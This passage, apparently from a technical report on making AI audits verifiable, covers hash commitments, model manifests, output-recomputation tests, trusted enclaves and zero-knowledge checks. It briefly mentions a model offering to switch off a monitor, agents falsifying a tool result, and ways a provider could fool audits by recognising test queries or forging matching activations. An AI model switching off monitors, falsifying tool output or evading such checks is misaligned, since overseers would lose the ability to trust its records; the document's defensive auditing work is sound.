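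An AI auditor could adopt the browsers' rule and refuse to consider any transcript without an inclusion proof against a witnessed root. A transcript that the developer wrote in June could then never pass as evidence from April. Monitors would be harder to copy. The bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, whereas an outsider reading a developer's log doesn't know what the evaluations should have found. A witness is no help with this, since Transparency.dev makes clear that witnesses don't look at what the records contain. And if the developer never logged a run at all, every proof will still be valid. (A later section covers the search for missing records.)

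### Committing to confidential transcripts

A developer may have good reasons not to hand over its transcripts in April. The transcripts might contain working instructions for a cyberattack, or the developer may still be negotiating a contract with the auditor. The developer can instead commit to the transcripts, which means giving the auditor a hash that doesn't reveal their contents but lets the auditor check later that they haven't changed.

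Suppose a developer builds a Merkle tree from 500 transcripts in April and sends the auditor the root and the number of transcripts. In June, the auditor asks for transcript 217. The developer sends the file and an inclusion proof of at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes. If the root computed from the file and the proof matches the April root, the auditor knows that the developer hasn't changed the transcript since then. The auditor should choose the transcript number after receiving the root, so that the developer can't know in April which transcripts to edit before building the tree.

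If a developer commits to data by giving the auditor its SHA-256 hash, the auditor can detect any later change to the data. The developer also wants the commitment to reveal nothing about the data before it is disclosed, and a plain hash may not be enough for that.

Hashing hides a long, unpredictable transcript well, but it offers almost no protection to a score, a name, a date or a yes-or-no answer, because the auditor can hash every possible value and see which one matches. If the developer commits to a record containing only the number of dangerous runs in 500, the auditor can try all 501 possible answers in a fraction of a second. A six-digit number would take up to a million guesses, which is also easy.

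The usual solution is a salt, a random value that the developer puts before the record when hashing it. The commitment becomes H(salt || record), and the developer keeps the salt secret until it reveals the record. With a 32-byte salt, the auditor would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts for each of the 501 answers, which is computationally infeasible.

Every record needs its own salt. If 498 records said "safe", 2 said "dangerous" and all 500 used the same salt, the tree would contain 498 copies of one hash and 2 of another, and anyone who saw the hashes could infer the result. An inclusion proof can also expose a neighbouring record. The proof for transcript 217 includes its neighbour's hash, so the auditor can guess the neighbour's contents if that record is short and has either no salt or a salt the auditor has already seen.

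*AuditWeave* can log the hash of a confidential document instead of its text. Its published design specifies a plain SHA-256 hash and doesn't mention a salt. An unsalted hash may be fine for a long contract or a large dataset, but a user with short records should add a salt.

If the developer loses or deliberately discards a transcript's salt, nobody can show that the transcript matches its commitment. Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp as invalid if its owner can't produce the document behind it, and an audit contract could include a similar rule. If the developer can't open a commitment, the auditor should count the record as missing, whatever the explanation.

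### Before the commitment

None of these methods shows that a record was true when the developer committed to it. Haber and Stornetta warned that a timestamp is generally evidence only that a document has not been back-dated.

An auditor can narrow the period in which the developer could have written the file. Bayer and colleagues observe that a document must have been written after any unpredictable event it mentions. The auditor could send the developer a random number at 09:00 and require the evaluation software to include it in the model's instructions. If the developer lodges the hash of the finished transcript at 09:35, the file must date from those 35 minutes. This would expose a developer that had prepared its transcripts the week before. But a language model could easily write a convincing fake that includes the random number in 35 minutes.

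*AuditWeave* states this limit itself, and adds that the tool does not check whether the information is correct. Kelsey said much the same about his own design with Schneier. In an email that Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, reproduced, he wrote that cryptographic audit logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. (Attested hardware, which a later section covers, tries to protect the moment of recording itself.)

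A commitment makes lying harder in one respect, because the developer has to decide what to falsify when it may not yet know which transcripts the auditor will ask for, which employees will talk or which other records will turn up. If it deletes a model call from a transcript before committing, and a gateway log later reveals the gap, the developer can't restore the call without the transcript failing to match the commitment.

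## Tying outputs to a particular model version

A witnessed root from April can show that nobody has changed transcript 217 since then, but not which system produced the transcript. The log identifies the model only as "model-5", and a developer can keep that name while changing almost everything about the system.

### Behind the name

The weights matter most, but a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, is probably the easiest part to change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates exposed users of the chatbot Grok on X to altered system prompts.

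The serving software, which runs the weights and picks each token, can also go wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools.

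Many providers also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the answers. A safety filter may block a request before it reaches the model, and a router may send easy questions to a cheaper model. Two customers who request "model-5" in the same minute could therefore be using different systems.

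### Meta's entry on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the entry came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed the entry was the model they could download, but the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

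Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. According to AINews, the public version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena scored it.

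Meta had partly disclosed the difference by naming the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The word "Experimental" was accurate but did not describe what Meta had changed. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that it was changing its own policies. If LMArena had required a hash of the weights with each entry, and Meta had reported it honestly, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the released files on the first day.

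### A manifest for transcript 217

A manifest is a signed list of the components of a tested system, with a hash for each. The example below is invented and shows only the first eight characters of each hash.

| Component | Entry | Hash | What a hidden change could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 96 files, checkpoint of 2 April | 7be41c90 | Put a different model behind the name |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit, conversion recipe 4 | 03fd8a5e | Make answers cheaper and slightly different |
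| Tokenizer and chat template | Version 2 | c1197f42 | Change how the model reads the same message |
| System prompt | 1,140 words | 5a60e3bd | Give the model other instructions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | e8827d16 | Make rare answers more or less common |
| Safety filters | Input filter 3.1, output filter 2.8 | 94b0cf73 | Let dangerous requests through |
| Routing rules | All requests go to these weights | 2d3e58a1 | Send some questions to another model |
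| Tools | Shell and file editor, no web access | b67f0924 | Let an agent do things it could not do in the test |
| Serving software | Program image, drivers, processor type | 40ca91ee | Introduce a bug like Anthropic's |

(A tokenizer splits text into tokens, a chat template arranges messages into the format the model expects, and top-p limits sampling to the likeliest tokens.)

The developer should give the manifest's own hash to a witness before the test and include it in every transcript. Separate hashes for each component let the auditor see whether the weights or a driver changed between April and June, without seeing the components themselves. A single hash for the whole system would show only that something had changed. Short entries, such as the sampling settings, need a salt, or the auditor could guess them from their hashes. If the router can choose between two models, the manifest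 must list both, and each transcript must record which one answered.

Like a signed transcript, a signed manifest can still be false, since the developer could have run something else. (The next section explains how attested hardware can confirm which components ran.)

### Model signing so far

Developers that publish their weights can already sign them with standard tools. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a model-signing project with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, and a format specification followed in June.

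Model-signing software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher then signs the manifest with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a signing service that ties signatures to online identities. To check a Sigstore signature, a user specifies the expected signer and the login provider that confirms the signer's identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

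NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the format too. These signatures protect people who download models against tampered copies. They are less useful to an auditor of a hosted model, because they cover the files in a folder, which would not normally include the hosting company's routing rules or live filters.

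Even when a model's weights are published, the signed files may not be the ones people use. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied models in GGUF, a format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. A developer may sign the full-precision weights, but somebody else usually makes and publishes the quantized version. That person can sign it too, but the signature won't show that it was faithfully converted from the original.

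To check the conversion, an outsider has to repeat it and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained GGUF weights. None of the 198 recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings of the conversion software), so an outsider could not rebuild any of them from the recorded inputs alone. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild over 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, bit for bit.

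The zero is partly due to the file format, which has no field for this information. When Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four well-documented repositories, they succeeded with seven on one type of processor and five on another. They had to work out a compiler setting that the publishers had not mentioned and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. An auditor who wants to repeat a conversion should therefore ask for the weights, the build environment, and any data the publisher used to calibrate the conversion.

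### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor of a closed model usually cannot hash its weights, but can send the same prompts to two systems and compare their answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the service being tested, then calculates whether answers differ more between the sets than within them.

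Let r and r′ be two reference answers to the same prompt, let a and a′ be two of the service's answers, and let k be the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average k(r, r′) + average k(a, a′) − 2 × average k(r, a)

Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service's are "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each set, two of the three words match, so the first two averages are both 2/3. Of the four pairs that cross the sets, two match in one word and two match in none, so the third average is 1/6. The MMD is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/6 = 1. If both sets came from the same system, the MMD would be close to zero.

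Four answers are far too few to rule out chance. With a realistic number of answers, the auditor can pool them, split them at random into two new sets and recompute the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the two systems differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected quantization or watermarking (hidden patterns in the text that identify its source) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected a switch to a different model family every time, but distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

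Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can query a model) that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could generate their own reference answers. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights. With a false alarm rate of at most 1% per endpoint, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

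Perplexity failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the reference answers, which a different sampling setting could explain, so the result is not proof that Perplexity had switched models. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed. He disclosed this, and the researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.)

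These early results reveal little about what the same companies serve today. An auditor could still use the test to compare the checkpoint a company supplies for a closed model with the product it sells. The auditor would first have to match the system prompt and settings, or the test would detect differences in those instead of in the model.

### Substitutions that escape

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods against a provider trying to evade them. Asking the model for its name was the easiest check to defeat. A system prompt that began "You are LLaMA" made models from other families misidentify themselves often enough to make the check unreliable, and models' answers about their own size or precision were almost always wrong.

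Quantization was difficult to detect from text alone. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish a model from its own 8-bit version, their accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores hardly helped either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

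They also had less success with the MMD test than Gao and colleagues. For smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. An auditor should therefore measure the test's detection rate on the particular model before treating a pass as reassuring.

A provider can also substitute the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a larger model's answers with those of its quantized version, the MMD test did no better than chance. This is because the MMD shrinks with the square of the substituted share, so at 20% it is 4% of its full value. The auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers for the same chance of detection. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims? (2026)* evaluates a newer test on 16 models and tries to estimate the substituted share directly.

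Collecting more answers won't help if the provider recognises the auditor. The provider could send familiar benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, and so pass any test built on those questions. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions that resemble ordinary traffic and sending them from accounts that nobody can link to the audit.

Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token, were the strongest software evidence of which model produced an output. They can even reveal whether the model was quantized, but the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider can decline to supply the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none.

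### Recomputing an answer

An auditor with a reference copy of the weights can run the recorded text through it and check whether the model would have produced that text. Exact agreement is too strict a standard because rounding differences, which also affect replays, can change the output. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of additions inside a model depends on the processor and how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

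*LLM-42* (2026) describes serving software that avoids the problem by replaying recent tokens in a fixed order of calculation and releasing them only if they match. Most services don't work this way, so auditors need checks that tolerate some rounding differences.

TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, chosen because rounding errors affect them least. A compact encoding reduces each set to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The auditor then runs the same text through the reference copy and compares its activations with the saved ones.

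A computer stores such numbers in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas are too far apart. In honest runs on different processors and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model.

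Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or missed cases in these tests, but they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in some of the same experiments, so this result may not hold elsewhere. They also warn that TOPLOC might miss slight fine-tuning or small changes to a prompt, and that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model are hard to tell apart. Karvonen and colleagues say that using a single threshold for all models is unsuccessful at detecting quantization.

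Checking an output with TOPLOC is much faster than producing it because a model can process a finished text all at once instead of writing it token by token. In one comparison, checking took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers belonging to many different people, reports using TOPLOC to check the computers' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. By contrast, one system that gives a full cryptographic proof would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

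TOPLOC has a more serious gap for an auditor worried about forged transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, feed it through the genuine model and save the resulting activations. The activations would match perfectly, even though the model never wrote the text. A developer could use this method to pass off an invented version of transcript 217 as real.

Token-DiFR also checks the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score. Many serving programs then add random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so an auditor with the same seed can reproduce it. An honest provider's tokens can then differ from the auditor's only because of rounding.

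Suppose at one point in the transcript, the auditor's copy gives "restart" a total of 5.3 and "disable" a total of 5.2. If the transcript has "disable" there, the divergence is 5.3 − 5.2 = 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it instead has a word with a total of −2.8, the divergence is 8.1, and somebody has probably changed the text or the model. The auditor averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

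Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens and needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. For one model, it couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from several types of processor, because differences between processors hid the effect. A related method that compares compressed activations needed two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but it shares TOPLOC's weakness against invented text.

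If the auditor chose the seed before the run, it would be very hard to invent an answer that fits that seed. A single altered sentence might not noticeably change the average divergence of a long transcript, so the auditor should also look for short stretches where divergence is high. The check covers only the text the model wrote. If an agent falsified a tool result before the model read it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, everything the model wrote afterwards would still pass.

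The auditor also needs the weights, which developers of closed models rarely share. Without a seed, the auditor can request answers at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, lets an auditor check outputs without holding the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to its full-precision model, and the service commits to the scores the model gave each possible token as it answers requests. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers. The proof shows how far the recorded scores are from those the committed model would give at full precision, without revealing the weights. Rounding produces small, stable distances, quantization spreads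 them out, and a different model makes them much larger.

Because the developer proves only a few answers, the service reportedly slows by only about 1%. Suppose the developer cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of the bad answers. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheating, and about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

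Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude one that would pay extra to serve a different model. But a developer that wanted to pass a safety audit might well pay extra, and might use a more cautious model only for the one request in 10,000 that looked like a test for dangerous behaviour. With the same 1% chance of catching each bad answer, the auditor would need about 3 million requests. Asking for proofs of the dangerous-looking requests themselves would make more sense.

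In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the developer commits to a record of the whole computation, then proves that a sample of the model's layers was computed correctly. The method works for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but computations outside the sample could still be wrong.

### Silent updates

Providers often change a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested the log probabilities for a single token, which costs very little. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

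If a provider doesn't return log probabilities, an auditor can look for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Even a small change to the model can alter their relative probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses such prompts to detect changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only the model's output. An auditor could run a check like this every day and repeat the expensive tests when it detects a change, though it can't identify what changed.

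If the researchers had watched all 189 endpoints for exactly four months, 37 changes would be a rate of about 0.6 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint tested in April would have about a 25% chance of having changed by October, and 44% by the following April. The figures for a large developer's own service could be quite different, since most of the changes were to open models hosted by other companies.

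### When an audit finding should expire

How long a finding lasts depends on what it was about, so an audit report should name the manifest it applies to and list the changes that would end each conclusion. A reasonable starting point might be:

| Finding | Changes that should end it | Changes it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack | New weights, new tools or a larger reasoning budget | A stricter safety filter |
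| The product refuses dangerous requests | New weights, precision, system prompt, filters, tools or routing | A new processor, if a recomputation check finds only rounding differences |
| The model offers to switch off a monitor in 2 of 500 runs | Any change that could affect the answers, including temperature | A change to billing or page design |
| Staff approved the April release before it went out | None, because it concerns a past event | All later changes, though each new release needs its own check |

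Developers cannot assume that a finding still holds after a small update on an unrelated subject, because new training can have effects beyond that subject. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, the MMD test could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles, though the experiment didn't show that the model had become less safe. Changes of precision also need care. Liu and Tsai describe a threat in which somebody prepares full-precision weights so that an honest quantization produces a harmful model, and a test of the original weights might not reveal the harm.

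Repeating a few tests may not show whether an update changed the model's behavior. Suppose the April model behaved dangerously in 2 of 500 runs and the updated model does so in 6 of 500. The observed rate tripled, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if nothing had changed. As with a replay, the auditor and the developer should agree on the number of runs and the criteria beforehand.

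The audit contract could require a new signed manifest for every update, and an expiry date in case the developer doesn't report an update. It should also allow for emergencies. A developer that discovers a security hole should fix it at once and send the new manifest afterwards. The affected findings should be suspended until the auditor has repeated the relevant tests.

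## Running evaluations so that the result can be proved

A signed manifest can't prove that the developer ran the system it lists, so an auditor would prefer a test result that includes evidence of which test code ran on which model.

Both sides also have something to protect. Developers rarely share their weights, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions, which might then end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Trusted hardware can protect both the weights and the questions. Cryptographic proofs can protect the weights without such hardware, but they can't protect the questions.

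### How a processor vouches for its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time a TEE starts and uses it to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

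As the TEE starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. The chip then signs these hashes, called measurements, in a statement called an attestation. The attestation also includes a random number that the auditor has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old one, and a public key that the TEE has just generated. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted channel that only this TEE can read.

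A measurement is useful only if the auditor knows which software it corresponds to. Ideally, the source code is public and outsiders can rebuild the program bit for bit. Then even one honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

The measurements record the software as it was when it loaded. An administrator who could log in remotely could change the software after the chip had signed the measurements, so the operating system inside a TEE has its remote login, keyboard and screen disabled.

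### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a full audit designed around this hardware. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. The audit then runs in up to three stages, each in a fresh TEE.

The optional first stage prepares a model that is too large for the TEE used in the audit. The developer checks the TEE's attestation, encrypts the model and uploads it. Software inside the TEE quantizes the model, hashes both versions, then encrypts the quantized version and returns it to the developer. It also publishes an attestation that the quantized version came from the original.

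In the audit itself, a new TEE publishes its attestation and public key. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE software hashes everything it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes a single overall score, along with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, in a public Merkle log, and shuts down. (In the published pseudocode, the chip signs only the two hashes. A working version would have to include the score, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.)

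The developer can't secretly repeat the audit until the score improves, because every TEE has a new key and the auditor would have to encrypt the questions again. Whoever hosts the TEE can still stop a run that seems to be going badly, and the design isn't meant to prevent this.

The third stage is for customers. A TEE downloads the earlier attestations, and the developer loads the model it wants to serve. If the model's hash doesn't match the attested one, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise the customer sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer and an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. If the answer contained an offer to switch off a monitor, as in transcript 217, the customer could show a regulator that the audited model wrote it.

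The design has six security goals:

| Goal | How the design meets it | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the weights and code | Testing a safer model |
| Audit verifiability | The attestation names the approved version of the test | Substituting easier questions |
| Confidentiality | Weights and questions are readable only inside the TEE | Training on the questions, or copying the weights |
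| Transparency | The operator publishes the TEE's software, build scripts and hashes | Hidden functions in the test software |
| Statelessness | Every session starts with blank memory and no permanent storage | One user's prompts reaching the next user |
| Output verifiability | Each answer comes with its own attestation | Serving customers a different model |

Schnabl and colleagues consider two kinds of adversary. One controls the network and can intercept, alter or forge messages. The other has physical access or administrator rights, and might copy the memory, return the machine to an earlier state, or look for side channels, such as timing differences that reveal what a program is doing. Both sides have to trust the maker of the hardware. Customers may be able to extract some information about the weights by asking enough questions, and the design does not prevent this.

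The preparation stage also has a weakness. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the quantized model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full model, but the attestation proves only how the quantized model was made. As the last section explained, someone can prepare weights so that the two versions behave differently. Auditing the version that customers get would be safer.

### What the prototype cost

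Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | In the TEE, 4 processor cores | Same number of cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE, 16-bit model |
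|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. By the paper's figures, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, mostly because it ran the model without one. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the cost of an ordinary processor with that of a GPU.

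Suppose the developer's 500 runs averaged 6,000 tokens each, or 3 million in total. They would take 19 days and cost $174 at the prototype's speed, compared with about four hours and $3.60 on the GPU. Few auditors would object to the cost, but 19 days is a long time for an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models would not fit.

GPUs that support TEEs have since removed most of this obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured 11.5% to 20.2% lower throughput on a single H100 when many requests arrived at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with carefully configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Their employer, Confidential.ai, works in this field, so the 1% to 3% figure may be a best case. Even a 40%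 loss would extend the four-hour run to less than seven hours.

Even a well-attested score can mislead on its own, as UK AISI found when one model's refusals counted as failures. An auditor using this design should also ask for the transcripts, or at least have the TEE publish a salted hash of each one.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Two organisations, each with secrets to protect, also have to agree on what to run. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this in a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes the pilot, which used an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

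None of the material was secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Each side provided a mock version of its material so a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the original. After both sides reviewed and approved the code, the TEE ran it, and the researcher who had started the evaluation received the results.

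With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation. Both sides could see the model's architecture, which a developer of a closed model would probably not accept. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main milestone of protecting both organisations' real confidential material.

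In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests that used real confidential weights and prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which two evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content.

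Here the developer also wanted to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code if software inside the TEE confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Redacted code could then multiply matrices, for example, but could not email the questions to an outside party.

The Gemini pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting the model's code to use only approved public functions would have been too much work, so some of Google's code remained uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild parts of the system software exactly, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. A TEE is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, so AVERI had to trust it more than a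 TEE is meant to require.

The published procedure also has no step for checking that the weights Google loaded were the ones its customers use. The third stage of Attestable Audits would help an auditor who is worried about a specially prepared model. The Gemini pilot mainly protected the questions, but it is still a large advance on five rows of public data.

A TEE could also let auditors examine a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), which sells TEE hosting, describes a design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which auditors can record a model's activations and alter them to see how its behaviour changes. The weights stay inside the TEE, and the software restricts what the auditors can take away.

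### What an outsider could check

The proposal in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) shows in detail what a third party could verify if a public agency used an AI model to help evaluate grant applications. The model would give each application a preliminary score, which a human panel would then consider. The agency would keep the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants couldn't tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant would need some way to challenge the score.

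For each application, the TEE would produce a signed bundle containing the model's output, the measurements, the attestation, a trusted timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output. When the agency adopted the approved model, rubric, instructions and software, it would sign a manifest of them and record it in a public log.

Suppose an applicant appeals against a score of 61. An independent appeals board could make five checks without seeing the model or the rubric:

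| Check | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| Does the attestation's signature lead back to the chip maker? | The bundle did not come from a genuine TEE |
| Do the measurements match the agency's manifest? | The agency used a different model, rubric or set of instructions |
| Does the output match its hash? | Somebody changed a 71 to a 61 afterwards |
| Does the original file match its hash? | The agency scored a different file |
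| Is the timestamp from a trusted service, and earlier than the appeal? | The agency produced the evaluation after the complaint |

An application could pass all five checks in the table and still have been treated unfairly. Before the text reaches the TEE, ordinary software removes hidden text, comments and other places where an applicant might have planted instructions to the model. If that software also dropped page 9, the checks would still succeed. To find the error, the board would have to convert the original file again and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the cleaned-up text.

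The manifest needs an independent keeper too, because an agency that controls it can approve anything. Bicakci also stresses that a biased model applied consistently would produce bad scores with valid attestations. The proposal reports no working prototype, so nobody knows yet how often the conversion step would cause disputes.

For transcript 217, a similar bundle could prove which model received which instructions and what it wrote. People would still have to judge whether those instructions were a fair test.

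### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that shows a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model and computes a proof that these weights produce this output from this input. The auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer and doesn't have to trust any chip maker.

These systems rely on random checks, which can be shown with a small matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's work. Suppose the developer claims that

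```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 43  51 |
```

The bottom right number should be 50. To check the answer without redoing the multiplication, the auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and writes them as a column. Multiplying the second matrix by this column gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed answer by the original column gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. The check would have missed this error only if the second random number had been 0, which almost never happens when the numbers are drawn from a range of billions.

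For large matrices, the check takes far less work than the multiplication. The developer must commit to its answer before learning the random numbers, or it could choose an error that the check would not detect. The auditor can see all the numbers in this example, whereas a zero-knowledge system runs similar checks on committed values that stay hidden from the auditor.

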